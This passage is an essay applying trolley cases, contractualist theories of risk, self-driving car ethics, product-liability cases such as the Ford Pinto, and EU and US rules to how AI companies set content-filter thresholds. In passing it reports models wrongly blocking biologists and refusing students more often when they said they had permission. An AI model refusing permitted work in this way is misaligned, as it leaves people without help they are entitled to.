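Thomson's trolley cases test a different idea, that diverting an existing danger is easier to justify than creating a new one. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) first describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless its driver turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson reports that everybody agrees the driver may turn it, though some feel uneasy. Almost nobody thinks a surgeon may cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Thomson thinks a bystander at a switch may also turn the trolley. Her proposed explanation, which Barnwell quotes, is that the bystander does something to the threat, while the surgeon does something to a person.

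Only some changes to a filter redirect a threat in this sense. A stricter filter on one subject redirects the threat if attackers give up on that subject and try another. More often, the team moves the protection instead. It makes the filter stricter about pathogens and, to stay within its limit on wrongful blocks, more lenient about health. The filter then lets through harmful health requests that it would otherwise have stopped.

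Lin gives a closer example. A self-driving car is waiting for children to cross the road when it detects a truck about to hit it from behind. It moves out of the way, sparing its passenger a minor injury, and the truck kills some of the children. Lin compares this to taking away a shield that someone is holding in front of gunfire.

Whether a team takes away protection depends on what people had before. With no filter, all 40 harmful health requests in the invented assistant's week get through. Filter A misses six of them, so a team that installs it where there was no filter exposes nobody to more of these requests. But a team that replaces filter B with filter A lets through five more than the week before. Both teams end up with the same filter and the same amount of harm. What people had before still matters somewhat, because they may have relied on the old protection, and the team could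 at least tell them that it has changed.

A company that released a model is also more like the trolley's driver than Thomson's bystander. Kamm (2024) discusses the version in which the driver redirects the trolley. A driver who does nothing will have driven into five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. The company therefore has more reason than a bystander to steer toward the smaller harm, but the comparison also raises the question of why it released the model.

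Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander. Oxford University Press's summary of her 2008 paper describes a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill the bystander himself. She argued that someone who would not die to save the five may not make a stranger die for them. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five, so he can't assume that it requires the stranger to. She concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto the stranger even when he can't turn it onto himself.

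Many people reject that conclusion, but the third track is useful for thinking about companies, because for them taking it usually means losing money or time rather than dying. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a better biology filter, but everyone else would have had to wait too, so releasing the model may have been right. But a company that could reasonably bear the loss itself can't honestly call its wrongful blocks unavoidable.

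### Prospects beforehand and losses afterward

All these decisions impose risks, and nobody knows in advance who will get hurt. One approach to such cases is contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. Under contractualism, a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Each person's objection is compared with other individuals' objections, and small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one.

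Contractualists disagree about whether a person's objection to a risky policy depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the ex ante view) or on the losses of the people who actually come to harm (the ex post view).

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die if all of them get it. On the ex post view, their deaths outweigh any other child's limp, so the first vaccine is the right one. On the ex ante view, the second is permissible because it offers every child better prospects.

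Frick then changes the example to a third vaccine, which saves 999,000 children without side effects but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify. The expected number of deaths is the same, but these 1,000 children have nothing to gain from the policy, so the ex ante view now forbids it.

Filters can differ in the same way. Suppose three filters protect a population of 1 million, including 1,000 people who share a trait such as a rare medical condition. The harm to each victim is equally serious.

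| Filter | Victims per year | Yearly risk in the group | Yearly risk for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left where they fall | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fewer errors, evenly spread | 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Fewer errors, all on the group | 2 | 1 in 500 | 0 |

The evenly spread filter is better for everybody than leaving the errors alone, so nobody can reasonably object beforehand, even though the team chose it knowing that about two people would suffer. The last filter harms equally few people, but members of the group face 200 times the risk they faced when nobody chose. They can reasonably object, and pointing to the eight people spared doesn't answer them, because the group bears all the remaining risk.

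This difference doesn't matter on the ex post view, since each of the last two filters harms two people equally badly. A lottery would help a little, because if the company drew the exposed group at random from 1,000 groups of the same size, everyone's risk before the draw would be 1 in 500,000. But the members of the chosen group could object again as soon as they learned the result. Microbiologists don't get a draw, because they know before a biology filter launches that it will mostly block them.

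The ex ante view has its own trouble with wide safety margins. Suppose a margin reduces everyone's yearly risk of dying from an engineered disease by 1 in 1 million. In a country of 100 million people, that saves 100 lives a year on average. It also keeps each of 1,000 microbiologists from doing some research that she values as much as a 1 in 10,000 reduction in her own risk of death. Each microbiologist loses about 100 times what any one person gains. Because the ex ante view compares prospects one person at a time, it implies that the company should drop the margin and accept 100 more deaths a year, which seems clearly wrong. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues more generally that the view has implications many of its supporters would find very hard to accept, and favors judging risks ex post.

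But James argues in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) that counting actual losses can rule out far too much. Most public policies create some risk of death, and one person's death outweighs almost any benefit to another individual. With enough users, even a very safe chatbot may eventually help someone to kill, and no single user's convenience could justify that. James also argues that a theory that considers only expected outcomes may be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

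Neither view gives an acceptable answer in every case, but each helps catch a particular mistake. A team can see when a plan singles out a group by looking at each person's prospects beforehand, and looking at the final losses keeps the team from treating a hundred deaths as a hundred million negligible risks.

People who lose out under a justified policy may still deserve compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why, because on that view people can't object afterward to a policy that was in their interest beforehand. For a wrongly blocked biologist, compensation might mean a refund or quick access to a less restrictive model. Charging her for the blocked request, as Anthropic later did in some categories, adds to her loss.

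### Cars that choose what to hit

The debate over how self-driving cars should crash is the closest precedent for deciding in advance who will suffer from a machine's errors. If a car can't avoid hitting another vehicle and is programmed to do the least harm, it should hit a sturdy Volvo rather than a car that offers less protection. Lin objects that this "very much resembles a targeting algorithm" and that the Volvo's owner bears the burden only because she cares about safety.

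In Lin's best-known example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm should hit him. That penalizes him for being careful and may encourage others to ride without helmets. Filters can also penalize people for being careful. In Campbell and colleagues' study of a cyberdefense competition, models refused students more often when the students said they had permission.

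The comparison with targeting is only partly right. The car selects its victim, but it would do better if the helmeted rider weren't there, so on Quinn's account it doesn't use him. A car that hit a heavy vehicle in order to stop itself would be using that vehicle and its passengers. Lin's complaint about fairness still applies in both cases.

Choosing at random would avoid favoring anyone, but Lin points out that it also ignores any good reasons for choosing. Random errors would be even worse in a filter, because a question about nerve gas would be as likely to get through as one about lock-picking.

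Germany's transport ministry appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to propose rules for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits choosing between victims based on age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

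These last two rules seem to conflict. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane full of innocent people to save others on the ground. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview about the rules, explains that the people on the plane are identifiable, while a programmer writing general rules doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It accepts programming that minimizes casualties if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, because it is then also in the interest of those who later become victims.

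That is essentially the ex ante view, and it would permit the evenly spread filter in the table but not the one that burdens a single group. Requiring an *equal* reduction seems too strict for filters, because almost any change helps some people more than others. Requiring only that nobody's overall risk goes up would be more workable.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. The commission also doubted that anyone can program the hardest choices in advance, because a general rule can't anticipate all the circumstances that a court can consider after a crash.

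Another of its rules is that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. For a chatbot, this rule would favor wrongful blocks over misses that do similar harm. A wrongful block mostly hurts a user, who at least benefits from the product, while a miss often hurts someone who has never used it. But a wrongful block can also hurt someone who isn't a user, such as a patient whose doctor needed the answer.

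Some argue that trolley cases are a poor guide to programming, and Nyholm (2018) surveys their arguments. In an earlier paper, Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out that a trolley case involves one person who decides on the spot and knows exactly what will happen, and that philosophers set aside legal responsibility. Carmakers decide in groups, long in advance and under uncertainty, and remain responsible for the results. The same is true of companies that build filters, so the car debate is a better precedent for them than the trolley problem. Lin suggests that companies explain their choices to the public before anyone gets hurt, which is more practical when the choice is about a topic than when it is about a particular person.

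### How people judge such choices

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans, published in 2016 and reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save just one pedestrian, only 23 percent approved. Most people therefore don't object to a machine deliberately sacrificing someone if it saves enough others.

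Participants were less willing to be the ones at risk. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a median answer of 59 if the government did not regulate such choices, and 21 if it required cars to minimize deaths. Many people seem to share the attitude of Thomson's bystander, who would sacrifice a stranger but not himself. But stated intentions are weak evidence of what people would actually buy.

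The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare, collected almost 40 million decisions. According to the news release on Scimex, people generally preferred to save more lives, to save humans over animals and to save the young. In the published results, the chance of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than the chance of sparing an old one. The German rules forbid favoring the young in this way. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample. Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and old people could still reasonably object.

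Public judgments about what a designer intended are also unreliable. In a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe, people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who approves a profitable program and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82 percent said he had harmed it intentionally. When the program helped, only 23 percent said he had helped intentionally, though his attitude was the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this research as a problem for double effect, because people may call a harm intended when they already disapprove of it. Someone angry about a safety margin may therefore insist that the company meant to hurt biologists, even if its plan didn't require hurting them.

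People may see less intention in a decision made by an algorithm, and get less angry about it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports this pattern in a series of experiments and links it to people attributing motives to humans but not to machines. If the pattern holds for filters, a company might escape blame for a burden its own staff chose to impose. It could lose that advantage if its internal documents became public, since juries have punished companies for putting a price on lives.

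## Who answers for a failure that was planned?

A team that writes down where its filter will fail, and why, creates evidence for any later lawsuit. Whether that document helps or hurts the company depends partly on what the court is deciding. The question may be whether the product was defective, or whether the company behaved badly enough to deserve punishment on top of paying compensation.

### When a known risk is a defect

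Every car design will lead to some deaths, and the law doesn't blame the manufacturer for all of them. Most US courts use a risk-utility test. In the American Law Institute's 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The test resembles a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

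B < P · L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose the invented assistant uses filter B, and someone gets hurt because it missed a pathogen request. Filter A makes just as many mistakes but does much less harm, so the victim's lawyer could present it as the reasonable alternative. If the assistant uses filter A, someone hurt by one of its six health misses has a weaker case. Filter B might have caught that request but is far more dangerous overall, so the victim would have to propose a third filter that catches more health requests without letting through anything worse.

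A failure is not a defect merely because someone chose where it would occur, and a written comparison of the options may help the company in court. Under a 1978 California decision, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, once a victim shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that tested several filters and kept the results can show them to the jury.

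It is less clear how far product law covers chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A badly chosen threshold sounds like a design problem, although the harm comes from the words that get through. A miss also usually involves a user who uses the answer to commit a crime. Defendants often argue that they couldn't have foreseen such a crime, but that is hard to argue if their own plan lists it among the expected misses.

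### The Pinto case

The best-known US case about an accepted risk is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1981. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

Ford's crash tests had already shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could puncture at 21 miles per hour. Individual design changes would have cost $1.80 to $9.95 per car. The car that hit Gray had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and a package costing $15.30 would have made the tank safe in a collision with a similar car at 34 to 38. The engineers signed off on the project, then their supervisors did, and so on up the chain until it reached three vice presidents. According to a former Ford executive, top management went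 ahead knowing about the danger and the cheap fixes.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount. California law required malice for punitive damages, and the court held that "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury was enough, even without a wish to hurt anyone.

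Ford objected that the jury instructions referred to disregarding "possible results" rather than probable ones. Ford argued that because a safer design is almost always possible, jurors could condemn nearly any design decision. The objection failed, but it raises a serious problem for filters, because any threshold short of blocking everything allows some misses that a stricter one would stop. If knowing about a possible miss were enough for malice, the companies that understood their filters best would be the easiest to punish.

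The evidence against Ford went well beyond such knowledge, because it showed that Ford had cheap repairs available and postponed them. A team that chooses the less harmful of two imperfect filters is in a much better position. Its position would be closer to Ford's if it knew of an inexpensive retraining method that would catch the pathogen requests and delayed using it to save money.

### The memo and the legend

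The famous calculation in the Ford Pinto case dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and Ford prepared it in response to a proposed federal regulation. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains this with reference to *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz. Schwartz's article corrected the popular account, in which Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, and went ahead.

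The legend also exaggerated the number of deaths. Federal investigators counted 27 in rear-end Pinto fires, while a magazine exposé had claimed at least 500. Decades later, a columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, repeated the exaggeration in a piece about Toyota before a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz's article.

Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford. The Court of Appeals of California based its account of management's decision on the crash tests, testimony and other internal reports. One report, discussed at an April 1971 meeting, described how much Ford would save by deferring even minimal fixes.

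The rollover calculation was also poor analysis. It compared $137.5 million in costs, at $11 per vehicle, with $49.6 million in benefits, and valued each of 180 burn deaths at $200,000. At any value above about $690,000 per death, the benefits would have exceeded the costs. Viscusi objects that $200,000 was roughly what courts awarded for lost income, which compensates a family but doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid dying.

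Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from the pay people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each get $910 a year for facing a 1 in 10,000 chance of death on the job, the group gets $9.1 million for one expected death. This doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that amount. The US Department of Transportation used the $9.1 million figure when Viscusi wrote.

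General Motors made the same mistake as Ford. In a 1973 memo, one of its engineers valued preventing fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59, so by that estimate it wasn't worthwhile. Viscusi recalculated the benefit using a value of $7 million per life and got $77. In 1999, a jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu.

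### What the mock jurors punished

These verdicts can't show whether jurors were punishing bad analysis or any analysis at all. Viscusi tested this with two experiments on almost 700 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million ($400 per vehicle) on a safer electrical system, but chose not to. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. The scenarios differed mainly in whether and how the company had weighed the costs.

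| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

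The third row is the most troubling. The company valued a life at $3 million, the figure federal regulators used at the time. The safer system cost $4 million per life saved, so rejecting it was the right decision by the regulators' method. Yet the median award was ten times as high as when the company had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests in *Corporate Risk Analysis* that the higher value of life served as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to show the company that it had set too low a value on life had to name a larger sum.

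The last row suggests that explaining the decision may help a company. Jurors learned that similar studies had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that the company had spent the money on changes that might save more lives at less cost. The median award fell to the level in the no-analysis scenario. But the second experiment had only about 100 people per scenario, so the drop from 85 to 76 percent could be due to chance.

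### The incentive to write nothing down

Given these results, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to calculate risks at all. Viscusi argues that US carmakers now avoid such calculations. They produced detailed risk analyses in the 1970s and 1980s, but he found no recent ones. In 2014, General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch after years of delay, and the 315-page report of its internal investigation mentioned no study of the switch's safety. The company had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". In meetings, staff used the "GM salute", folding their arms and pointing at each other to show that the problem was someone else's.

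A simple calculation would have favored an earlier recall. The company's own early count was thirteen deaths, which come to $118 million at $9.1 million each, and the estimated cost of the recall was $100 million. Viscusi's explanation for why nobody did this calculation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Large organizations avoid bad news for many reasons, and the investigation didn't trace the silence to old verdicts.

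A filter team could copy this behavior by choosing a threshold in conversation and recording only the number. The threshold would still imply how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but nobody outside the team would know whether anyone had considered that.

Several scholars doubt that the mock juries justify that much fear. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, points out that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in a real trial. He also questions Viscusi's explanation, hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. All of Viscusi's participants knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't easily explain why they punished some companies more than others. Jurors may instead reject trading lives for money. That would be a moral disagreement, not an error that better instructions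 would correct.

Replacing juries with judges wouldn't necessarily help. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than mock jurors did. But MacCoun cites a reanalysis that found roughly equal hindsight bias in judges and mock jurors. MacCoun also notes that the study compared judges with individual jurors, although groups seem somewhat less prone to the bias than individuals.

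Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes a larger set of jury experiments, published in a book that Viscusi co-wrote. Exxon funded much of this research and cited it while fighting a multibillion-dollar verdict against it. Vidmar objects that the scenarios were very short, favored the victims and left out the defendant's arguments about damages. Real punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, and slightly more than 7 percent of these, or fewer than two a year, were in product cases. They may still frighten companies, since one enormous verdict gets more attention than many small ones. But courts can reduce them, as the judge did in Grimshaw's case.

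Silence can also cost a company more if the penalty takes concealment into account. Viscusi recommends dividing the harm by the chance of detection:

penalty = harm / probability of detection

The right penalty is the harm divided by the chance of tracing it to its cause. If the chance of linking the ignition switch to all the harm was 1 in 10, the right penalty for $118 million of harm was $1.18 billion. Investigators may rarely trace a crime back to a chatbot's answer, so this formula would produce high penalties when a safety defense fails to block such an answer, though juries don't currently use it.

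Viscusi also proposes a safe harbor. If a company uses federal methods and the official value of life, and finds that a safety measure isn't worth its cost, it could use the analysis in its defense, but the victim's lawyers couldn't introduce it. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favored the measure and it rejected the measure anyway. This would work less well for filters. Carmakers have decades of crash statistics, but a company running a filter can only guess how many pathogen requests are harmful and how much a miss adds to the danger. It could get legal protection for almost any threshold by choosing convenient guesses, so an independent reviewer would have to approve the estimates first.

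### Land that is supposed to flood

Flood engineers have openly planned for failure for about a century. If a river carries more water than its levees can hold, it will break through somewhere. Engineers can raise every levee and leave the location of the break to chance, or prepare a place where the water will do less damage.

In 2011, flooding on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers threatened Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people, and strained levees across the region. On May 2, the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up part of its own levee at Birds Point, Missouri. The river fell, and the water covered about 130,000 acres of farmland and around 100 homes, whose residents had already left.

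Congress had authorized this floodway in 1928, after a disastrous flood the year before. The government bought flowage easements, or rights to flood private land, over most of the area. The operating plan specified the river level at which the Corps could act, and one officer, Major General Michael Walsh, gave the order. Missouri sued to stop him, but a federal judge and the Supreme Court both refused to intervene. Some landowners later sued for compensation, arguing that the flood went beyond what their easements allowed. The Corps has since rebuilt the levee, and the floodway is still part of the river's flood defenses.

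The Addicks and Barker reservoirs, which protect Houston, show what can happen when a government plans a failure without buying the right to flood the land. The Army Corps of Engineers built the dams in the 1940s. They hold back water only during storms, and the government didn't buy all the land that a full reservoir would cover. Developers built subdivisions on the rest. When Hurricane Harvey struck in August 2017, the water behind Addicks rose about six feet above the edge of government land, and thousands of homes behind the dams flooded.

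In December 2019, the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had taken a flowage easement from the upstream owners and owed them compensation. The design had made such flooding foreseeable for decades, so the Corps couldn't treat the damage as a weather accident. The court awarded compensation for a first group of test properties in 2022, and the government appealed. People below the dams, whose homes flooded when the Corps released water, lost in 2020, when another judge ruled that they had no property right to perfect flood control. A federal appeals court revived their case in 2022.

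The constitutional rule behind these cases applies to governments, so someone hurt by a company's filter can't use it. Birds Point is still a good precedent for planning. The government publicly chose which land to flood, paid most owners in advance and made clear who would give the order. A company that blocks nearly all biology requests could likewise tell biologists before launch and budget for refunds or alternative access. It can't make the same arrangements for people harmed by requests the filter misses, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

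### What Europe requires

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model released earlier may be covered if a later update changes it enough to count as a new product.

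Keeping no records would be risky under the directive. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can often escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense depends on what anyone could have known, so not looking for defects doesn't help the company. The maker of a defective filter also remains liable when someone else's act, which could include a jailbreak, contributed to the damage.

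The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. Someone whose request is wrongly blocked gets no compensation unless the refusal leads to one of those harms. A company that set its thresholds only to limit this liability would therefore count the cost of misses and ignore most wrongful blocks.

The EU's AI Act regulates some of these decisions before anyone gets hurt. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must identify foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act requires this judgment for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it doesn't define "acceptable". Providers must also test against thresholds they set in advance and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force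 since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could misuse it.

Developers of the most capable general models have separate obligations, which they can meet by signing a code of practice. Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires them to define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case their assessments are wrong or people get around their safeguards. This comes closer than any other rule here to requiring a plan for failure, though developers still choose the tiers.

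The Digital Services Act requires social networks and other services that carry users' content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest services must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. That would help reveal the kind of gap Tasawong and colleagues found in Southeast Asian languages, though not in those languages themselves. The Act doesn't require companies to weight errors by severity. It applies clearly to Meta's filters, but less clearly to a chatbot that writes its own answers.

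### What US states require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. METR quotes a provision requiring the framework to describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law uses that term only for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the failures discussed here, such as help with fraud against small shops, fall far below that scale. Developers can remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or public safety, so they don't have to tell attackers where a filter is weak. They must explain what they remove and keep the full text.

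*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Viscusi's estimate puts the loss from 50 deaths at $455 million, so the fine alone would be a weak deterrent. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and another California law, also in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates duties similar to those in Senate Bill 53 from 2027.

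| Rule | What the company must decide | What it must record or disclose | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing in advance | Relevant evidence, if a court orders it | Nothing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Risk management and test records | Accuracy, in the instructions for use |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers and when a risk is acceptable | A framework and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office | Summaries, where these help reduce risk |
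| Digital Services Act | No particular error rate | The basis for its published figures | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | The full text of anything it removes | Its framework and a report on each new model |

None of these rules requires a company to publish, for each subject, how often its filter misses harmful requests or how many harmless ones it blocks. Governments may also act outside such rules, as the US did when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026.

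### Who signs for the remaining risk?

The US military decides more directly who answers for a known hazard. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate the severity and likelihood of the harm each hazard could cause, which together give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. They first try to remove the hazard or reduce it through design, and turn to warnings and training last. An official with the right authority must then accept the remaining risk in writing before anyone is exposed to it.

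The greater the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. If the chance that a fault will kill someone over the equipment's lifetime is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000, the risk is serious, and the executive in charge of a group of programs has to accept it. If the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the risk is high, and the head of acquisition for the whole service has to accept it. A program manager can accept only medium and low risks. A representative of the equipment's users also has to agree to serious and high risks.

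An AI company could apply this to a filter subject by subject. A product manager might sign for the expected health misses, while only the chief executive could sign for the pathogen misses. A biologist or a security professional could represent users who face wrongful blocks. The likely victims of misses are harder to represent because most of them don't use the product. Estimates of how often the filter will fail would also be much less reliable than those for equipment that engineers can test to destruction, because attackers change how often a weakness causes a miss.

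Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies had documented little of this. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent. Only Anthropic, which scored 75 percent, described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the other eight apparently documented no such role. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

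The frameworks were also vague about what risk such an officer would be accepting. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Many said that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who had the final say. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so each could still meet its own standard if all of them became more careless.

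The scores measure what companies have documented, which may differ from what they do. A company may have a capable risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a detailed framework that managers ignore, and some companies may have improved their frameworks since the review. The overall scores, from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, also depend on how Stelling and colleagues weighted their criteria. But outsiders can't hold a risk officer to account if they don't know the position exists. The criteria aren't impossibly strict, either. A company that matched the best practice documented by any of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

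A signature doesn't guarantee a good decision. Ford's engineers and executives approved the Pinto at every level, and it went on sale with a fuel tank that had failed Ford's own tests. Those approvals later helped the court establish that senior managers had known about the danger. The AI Act also requires someone to sign a declaration, with their name and position, that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. But the signer doesn't have to list the failures the company expects or explain why it accepted them.
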